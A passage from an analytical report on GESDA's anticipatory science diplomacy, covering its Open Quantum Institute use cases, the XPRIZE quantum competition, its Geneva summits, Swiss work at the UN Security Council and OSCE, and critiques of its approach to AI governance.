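2. They let the qubits interact for a while without trying to control the details. The interaction mixes the numbers in complicated ways.
3. They measure the qubits, often at several moments, and treat the results as a new description of the molecule.
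4. An ordinary machine-learning program learns to predict the molecule's properties from that description.

Only the last step involves training, which avoids the difficulty of tuning an error-prone quantum circuit. The method should also need a much smaller machine than a full simulation of a molecule's chemistry. GESDA's *The Open Quantum Institute* (2022), its first paper on use cases, said such simulations would need fault-tolerant computers with many thousands of qubits. To pass the review, the antibiotics team had to estimate how large a machine it would need, but Yiannouli gives neither that estimate nor any results.

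The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Reservoir Computing Could Give Drug Discovery a Boost* (2025) describes the closest evidence on performance, a separate study in which researchers used the method to predict the properties of molecules in a public drug dataset. The method matched or beat ordinary machine learning when there were few training examples and offered no benefit when there were many. This is encouraging for antibiotics if the team has only a few tested compounds to learn from. But the researchers simulated their qubits on an ordinary computer, so a quantum computer is unnecessary at that size. One would be useful only if a group of qubits too large to simulate gave better predictions, which simulations cannot show.

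Damien Somé of GARDP sat on the panel that assessed the social impact of the eight proposals, and GARDP was a partner in the only proposal that passed. Yiannouli does not say whether Somé stepped aside when the panel assessed it.

A second case may have reached simulation since. UN-Habitat, the UN agency for cities, is working with the technology firm Reply and the quantum computer maker Pasqal on where to put sensors that detect leaks in water pipes. A city can afford only a few dozen sensors for a network with thousands of junctions. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to place 30 sensors among 1,000 junctions, so no computer can check them all. Pasqal's machines hold individual atoms, which the team can arrange to mirror the network's layout. Industrial News' *Harnessing quantum to tackle water leak detection* puts the project in the simulation phase, but Yiannouli named only the antibiotics case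 in September 2025. The quantum method would have to beat the ordinary search programs engineers already use, which find good layouts without checking every one.

### The XPRIZE competition

GESDA also backs a prize for quantum applications, with Google's quantum division and its charity, Google.org. XPRIZE, an American foundation that organises technology competitions, runs the three-year, $5 million competition. The Quantum Insider's *XPRIZE Quantum Applications Names Seven Finalists Advancing Approaches Toward Real-World Impact* (2025) reports 817 expressions of interest from 82 countries and 376 registered teams. The judges chose seven finalists from 133 submissions, and the finalists shared $1 million, according to Google's *The 7 finalists in the XPRIZE Quantum Applications competition*.

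Many of the other entries failed because they did not establish an advantage over existing computers, which is difficult throughout the field. XPRIZE's *From Promise to Proof* says that teams often applied a known quantum method without showing that it would beat a strong ordinary one, or chose an appealing problem without explaining why existing computers could not handle it.

XPRIZE then reopened the competition to new and returning teams until March 2026. According to its *From Wildcard Entry to Impact*, XPRIZE received 62 submissions and chose five, which brings the field to twelve. It is due to award the remaining $4 million in March 2027. Up to three winners will share as much as $3 million, and two to five runners-up will share the rest.

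The finalists have to specify the hardware they would need, show that their method is faster or more accurate than the best method for ordinary computers, and estimate the benefit to society. They do not have to solve the problem on a quantum computer, because the judges accept projections for fault-tolerant machines that do not exist yet. The prize could therefore produce better algorithms, but it will not provide evidence by 2027 that any of them has benefited people.

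The prize's link to the SDGs is also loose. The first seven finalists work mainly on simulating materials and molecules, with possible uses in solar cells, batteries and drugs. Their leaders are in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Hungary, so the prize has done more for established research groups than for the countries the institute wants to include.

### Members, money and the end of the pilot

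The institute counts more than 500 people in its community. Its charter has three levels of involvement. Members are institutions that contribute to at least one line of work for a year, partners have a longer record, and "friends" are individuals who support its aims. Gual Soler says the membership includes countries that are not quantum powers. But the charter reserves membership and partnership for institutions, so governments seem to take part through their diplomats without formally joining. Participating organisations sign the *OQI Framework Agreement* with CERN.

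CERN and GESDA co-chair the 35-member advisory committee that guides the work. The Open Quantum Institute's *OQI Advisory Committee* lists among the members the ambassadors of Morocco and the Netherlands, a UN climate official and Matthias Troyer, a senior executive at Microsoft's quantum division.

Private Banker International reported that UBS had pledged up to 2 million francs a year and that the bank's chief risk officer at the time was to join the advisory board. The pledge would come to at most 6 million francs over the pilot. Neither CERN nor the institute seems to have published a full budget, and the value of the staff, premises and machine time that others contribute is unclear.

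The pilot is due to end in 2026. As of early December, neither CERN nor the institute appears to have announced what will follow. The institute was still supporting events that autumn, including the one in Kenya.

### Does the institute prove GESDA's method?

Gual Soler calls the institute "a real, working example of anticipatory science diplomacy in action", and there is a reasonable case for this. UN agencies have had a chance to learn what quantum computers might do for them before companies start selling them the machines, and to drop ideas that would not work. The three closed cases are useful in that sense. Students in Egypt and Pakistan got training that would otherwise have been hard to find.

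The institute also gives governments a place to talk while they tighten export controls on sensitive technology. China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all contributed to the May 2026 conference. CERN is a good host because each of its 25 member states has one vote regardless of how much it pays, and the EU attends without a vote, as The Quantum Insider's *What CERN Brings To Quantum* points out. But neither the United States nor China is a member state, so CERN's neutrality in a dispute between them depends on its reputation.

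The timetable is a serious problem for an institute built around the SDGs, which expire in 2030. The 2022 paper on use cases described its chemistry applications as many years away, and industry does not claim that the machines are ready either. *Quantum for Good and the Societal Impact of Quantum Computing* (Troyer, Benjamin and Gevorkian, 2024) describes a fault-tolerant quantum supercomputer as something that companies, governments and universities still have to build. The institute's charter already allows for work beyond 2030 by referring to whatever goals succeed the SDGs.

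The institute also depends on companies that gain if governments and UN agencies come to see quantum computing as important. Hardware makers donate the machine time, and a bank provides the money. Four of the twelve scientists who reviewed the use cases worked for Google, IBM, Microsoft or NVIDIA. This does not seem to have made the reviews lenient, since only one proposal in eight passed. The larger risk comes from starting with quantum computers and looking for problems they might solve. An agency that wanted to find leaks or new antibiotics as soon as possible would compare every available method, including AI.

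GESDA got a new organisation running within a few years and persuaded CERN to take it in. It has not yet shown that its founders were right to argue, from the case of gene editing, that starting early leads to better rules. Scientists and diplomats started discussing quantum computing early, and so far their talks have led to briefings and reports, while governments have introduced their own export controls.

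## Summits, the UN Security Council and the dispute over anticipatory science diplomacy (2021 to 2026)

GESDA brings scientists and diplomats together mainly at the Anticipation Summit, which it has held in or near Geneva every October since 2021. It cannot itself make governments act on what they hear there, and depends largely on the Swiss foreign ministry for that. The ministry took GESDA's ideas and some of its experts to the UN Security Council and later to the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

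### How the summit works

The October 2025 summit, held at CERN, followed the usual format. GESDA's *2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit Impact Report* (2025) reports 90 speakers, more than 40 public sessions and over 1,000 participants, some of them online. The speakers included the Swiss foreign minister, the heads of CERN and the International Telecommunication Union, ambassadors, university researchers and people from Google DeepMind and IBM.

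In ten of the sessions, researchers briefed the audience on topics from the Radar. Nici Wenderoth of ETH Zurich, for example, expected digital technology to transform sleep research within five years and thought people might engineer their sleep precisely for healthy ageing in 25 years. The briefing also raised the possibility of advertisers exploiting such methods.

Delegates also met in ten closed workshops to draft recommendations on subjects such as access to quantum computers and the use of new technologies as weapons. In two role-playing exercises, set in 2035 and 2045, participants had to govern a quantum breakthrough or handle a cyber crisis involving brain implants.

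GESDA measures the summit mostly by attendance and publicity. It counted 238 press articles about the 2025 meeting, twice as many as the year before. But 66 per cent of the coverage came from one session with the Turkish business leader Güler Sabancı, which Turkish media reported widely. That leaves about 80 articles on everything else, compared with roughly 120 in total for 2024. GESDA's 42 summit videos had 5,994 views, or about 140 each. These figures are little help in judging whether any government changed its policy.

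In 2025 GESDA decided to build a coalition on brain-computer interfaces, devices that read or stimulate brain signals. They could help people with paralysis, epilepsy or severe depression, but they could also expose very private information. GESDA's *5th Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit concludes* lists the organisations GESDA was talking to, including the OECD, the WHO Foundation, the Qatar Foundation, EPFL and Geneva's university hospitals. Aebischer told the summit that GESDA would take a more formal approach to creating an ethical framework. None of the headlines on GESDA's *Press Release* page from then until May 2026 mentions the coalition, so its progress is hard to judge.

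An earlier programme, on the future of peace and war, has moved slowly. GESDA, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Columbia University started it in 2023, and GESDA said it would eventually lead to a permanent forum to advise policymakers on future conflicts. The programme still had a GESDA lead in October 2025, but there is no sign of the forum. GESDA's *New Initiatives* page lists peace and war among the fields whose potential the organisation is still assessing.

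### The October 2026 summit

The sixth summit opened on 14 October 2026 at Palexpo, Geneva's convention centre. GESDA had announced a three-day event, but the news agency report in La Télé's *L’IA et les records de vitesse de la science au menu* (2026) describes nearly 1,000 people meeting over two days. Brabeck-Letmathe told participants that research that once took years now took months, weeks or even days, and that people needed to take time to anticipate the next breakthroughs.

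Andersen said AI would be "everywhere" on the agenda. GESDA had organised the programme under five headings: people, machines, life, planet and society. AI came under machines, with quantum computing and robotics, where the question was "what rules can the world still agree on?" AI also came under society, with education, disinformation and digital warfare.

The main new development was the first meeting of a network on innovation and the dual uses of AI, civil and military. The network could matter a great deal, since the same model may help a hospital or an army, and export controls on one use easily affect the other. But GESDA does not seem to have published the network's members or decisions. Without a membership list, outsiders cannot tell whether the network includes the companies that build the leading models or the armed forces that use them.

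Andersen linked the programme to the AI Summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. GESDA does not appear to have a formal role in the summit. The foreign ministry has its own project lead, Ambassador Markus Reubi. In April 2026 Reubi and Ambassador Thomas Schneider of the Federal Office of Communications moderated a preparatory workshop for about 40 people in Zurich. Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026) says ICT4Peace, another Swiss foundation, organised the workshop at the government's invitation. According to ICT4Peace's *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event* (2026), the findings were to inform Switzerland's strategy for the summit.

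This is close to the job GESDA's founders intended for the foundation. GESDA may well contribute informally, since it shares people with the foreign ministry, but the government has other ways to prepare for a summit on AI.

### The 2025 framework

GESDA set out its method in July 2025, when others were also revising the idea of science diplomacy. Gual Soler describes two revisions from February 2025. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Royal Society reduced the three activities in their 2010 account of science diplomacy to two: the effect of science on diplomacy and the effect of diplomacy on science. The second now includes export controls as well as cooperation. The European Union's framework replaced the motto "open to the world" with "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Both revisions reflect the fact that governments increasingly treat research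 as a source of power.

GESDA accepts this too. Its answer is to act during what it calls the "anticipatory window", the time between an advance becoming conceivable and people using it. The framework has four pillars:

- **Science anticipation** means identifying the advances most likely to change humanity and the planet, which is the Radar's job.
- **Honest brokering** means getting scientists, diplomats, companies and citizens to discuss those advances early.
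- **Global action** means designing and testing small versions of international solutions.
- **Capacity building** means training leaders to understand and govern new science.

The Open Quantum Institute is the framework's showcase for all four.

The first of two choices that distinguish GESDA's approach from others is its emphasis on opportunities. Gual Soler complains that most frameworks for governing emerging technology concentrate on threats, and wants discussions to start from practical uses instead of abstract principles. GESDA also says it wants to reduce risks, but it thinks a useful project is a better way to bring people into discussions than a list of dangers.

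The second is "plurilateralism", in which coalitions of willing governments, companies, universities and foundations start work before all states agree. If their prototype succeeds, the UN or another international body can adopt and expand it. GESDA hopes this will avoid the deadlock that often stops negotiations among nearly 200 countries.

### Switzerland takes GESDA to the Security Council

GESDA's main diplomatic result outside quantum computing came during Switzerland's term on the UN Security Council in 2023 and 2024. Professor Funmi Olonisakin, whom the Swiss FDFA described as a GESDA project partner, was one of three invited speakers at a Swiss-led debate on trust and peace in May 2023. A year later, Switzerland held an informal Council meeting about science and brought speakers from GESDA and ETH to New York, according to A Plus for Peace (2024), the Swiss government's website on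 its Council work.

The formal debate followed on 21 October 2024, under the title "Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security". The United Nations (2024) reported that the Council heard from four experts and adopted a presidential statement, which needs the agreement of all 15 members but, unlike some resolutions, does not bind states. The *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024) reaffirms the Council's responsibility for peace and says that scientific developments "can play a role in upholding that responsibility".

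Gual Soler says that the statement recognised the role of science in the Council's mandate for the first time, and that the Council became more willing to take scientific advances into account systematically. Security Council Report (2024), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, notes that members had periodically discussed what science could do for peace. The statement was the first Council text devoted to the subject, and getting Russia, China and the United States to agree to any text in October 2024 was an achievement.

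Swiss diplomats deserve most of the credit because they requested the debate, proposed the draft and negotiated it with the other members. None of the four experts listed in the United Nations' *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security* (2024) represented GESDA. They were the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, the president of a Geneva centre on security governance, and two neuroscientists from Lausanne, Jocelyne Bloch and Grégoire Courtine.

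GESDA supplied expertise, speakers for the earlier meeting and probably some of the language, since "anticipating" is GESDA's own term. Switzerland might have raised science anyway, but GESDA gave the country people who had been working on the subject and a reason to present it as a Swiss speciality.

Switzerland also used the debate to promote GESDA. In its speech, on A Plus for Peace, it said the foundation had produced "concrete results" and cited the Open Quantum Institute and the Anticipation Gateway Initiative, then ten days old. Both are GESDA projects, so they show what GESDA has started but not what states have done differently because of it. GESDA's framework, published nine months after the debate, names no later Council decision that relied on the statement.

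The same division of labour continued in 2026, when Switzerland chaired the OSCE, whose 57 member countries include Russia and the United States. GESDA's *Switzerland launches anticipation of technologies at the OSCE* (2026) reports that Hengartner, who chairs its Academic Forum, spoke at a committee meeting in Vienna in January at the foreign ministry's request. He asked the members to pay attention to space, advanced AI, neurotechnology and quantum technology, and Switzerland planned a conference on the subject in Geneva for that May. GESDA can present its forecasts to governments this way, but mostly when Switzerland is chair.

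### Objections to the model

Scholars of responsible innovation, who study how societies can steer research while it is under way, ask whether foresight helps people challenge predictions about technology or makes the predicted future seem settled. GESDA has given them evidence for both answers. In its press release on the OSCE speech, GESDA stated flatly that "within 25 years, autonomous AI systems will operate in a variety of fields". A diplomat who reads that will probably ask how to prepare for such systems rather than whether anyone should build them.

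On the other hand, a panel at the 2025 summit titled "Can We and Should We Rewrite Nature?" discussed whether local communities should share control over attempts to alter ecosystems. Its example was New Zealand's Whanganui River, which has legal personhood under an arrangement between the government and Māori. GESDA's role-playing games also present the future as something players can change. The method can therefore open a question to debate, but the choice of question matters more than the forecast.

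GESDA's own 2026 Radar includes a related warning, a "Science Lens" in which Leonelli and Williams caution against preferring "more" and "quick" innovation. This fits poorly with GESDA's emphasis on speed elsewhere. The theme of its 2024 summit was "The Great Acceleration", and GESDA quoted Fasel, the Swiss state secretary, as saying there that "the best way to accelerate is to anticipate". The framework also promises projects that move faster than ordinary diplomacy.

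GESDA could reply that moving quickly on rules is different from moving quickly on technology, and that slow diplomacy helps whoever is already ahead. This is a good reply for safety rules but a weaker one for GESDA's own projects, which are mostly meant to speed up useful applications. GESDA deserves credit for publishing the criticism, though the framework came out three months before the Lens and so could not address it.

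Mazibrada and co-authors, in an article on the human right to science, argue that anticipation also needs diplomacy within science. Researchers have conflicts over data, credit and who benefits, and these persist when scientists advise diplomats. At the 2025 summit, Christian Happi, a Nigeria-based genomics researcher, gave the example of disease outbreaks in Africa, where a European or North American expert would typically take a sample away and report the cause two years later. Many African countries that helped to track Covid-19 then struggled to get vaccines.

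In GESDA's defence, Happi chairs one of its Radar committees and told this story on its stage. The framework also discusses the EU's idea of "diplomacy in science", in which scientific institutions negotiate and pursue their own aims. But inviting researchers from more countries does not by itself settle who gets the benefits. Someone has to negotiate how to share them, and GESDA's four pillars do not make clear who.

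Plurilateralism raises a problem of legitimacy because a coalition of the willing consists of those who have the means to take part, and its design may be hard to change by the time other countries join. For the brain-computer interface project, for example, GESDA said it was gathering foundations, banks, medical institutions and companies, and the partners it named included no national government. Yet waiting for every state to agree could mean having no rules at all, and a small project is easier to correct than a treaty. The approach is reasonable for testing an idea, but it is harder to defend if the coalition's ethical framework becomes the standard before the countries and patients it affects have had a say.

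The emphasis on opportunities has a similar limit. Companies and investors usually promote a technology's benefits already, while nobody profits much from looking for its risks, so a publicly funded foundation may be more useful doing that work. The emphasis does make sense in quantum computing, where many governments had heard about the threat to encryption but few had thought about uses for antibiotics or water leaks. It also suits poorer countries that worry more about missing a technology than about its dangers.

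GESDA also has to justify its place among the many Geneva bodies that deal with technology, which is especially difficult for AI. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, held its second conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva in June 2026, four months before GESDA's dual-use network met. UNIDIR (2026) says it started the series partly because people tended to discuss military AI either as a question of law and global norms or as one of technical design. GESDA brings scientists and diplomats together for a very similar reason. Its best justification is that it looks 25 years ahead and covers many sciences at once, but a network on the current uses of AI gives up much of that advantage.

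### Does the model work for AI?

AI should have been a good case for GESDA, which had made it a priority in 2020. Andersen writes in the foreword to the 2025 summit report that the 2021 Radar anticipated conversational AI a year before ChatGPT. If so, GESDA had the warning and the mandate to act on it. It later created an institute for quantum computing but nothing comparable for AI, and governments were no better prepared for ChatGPT as a result.

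Gual Soler acknowledges that companies introduced AI before anyone had given enough thought to international rules, and that their incentives sometimes differed from society's. A few large corporations increasingly control its development, largely beyond the oversight of states and international organisations. A correct forecast does not change this. Governments can act on a warning only if they have some power over the people building the technology, and plurilateral coalitions work only if those people want to join. Quantum companies had a reason to work with GESDA because they were looking for uses for their machines, whereas the leading AI companies already have plenty of users.

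Early warning could still help with the parts of AI that are not yet in wide use, such as general-purpose robots, and with effects that take longer to appear. It could also give officials time to learn the subject before a crisis. For systems already in use, governments mainly need to know what those systems are doing now. Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, reports that participants in a discussion of that summer's meetings broadly agreed that independent evaluation was needed beyond the government AI safety institutes, as was more data on how people use AI. GESDA's workshops do not produce independent evaluations or data on AI use.

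Other bodies have taken the lead on AI rules. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to IISD (2026). The International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit set up a new global commission. Wyckoff also points to the presence of company leaders at these meetings and to China's plans for an alternative structure.

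So far, no AI rule or international agreement can be traced to GESDA. Its ten press releases from October 2025 to May 2026 announced quantum projects, the OSCE work and partnerships with India, South Africa and Chinese institutions, but no agreement on AI. GESDA may have influenced officials in ways that leave no record, since a diplomat who learns something at a summit rarely cites it in a negotiation. To show this, GESDA would need to identify a decision that someone made differently because of its work, and it has not yet named one for AI.
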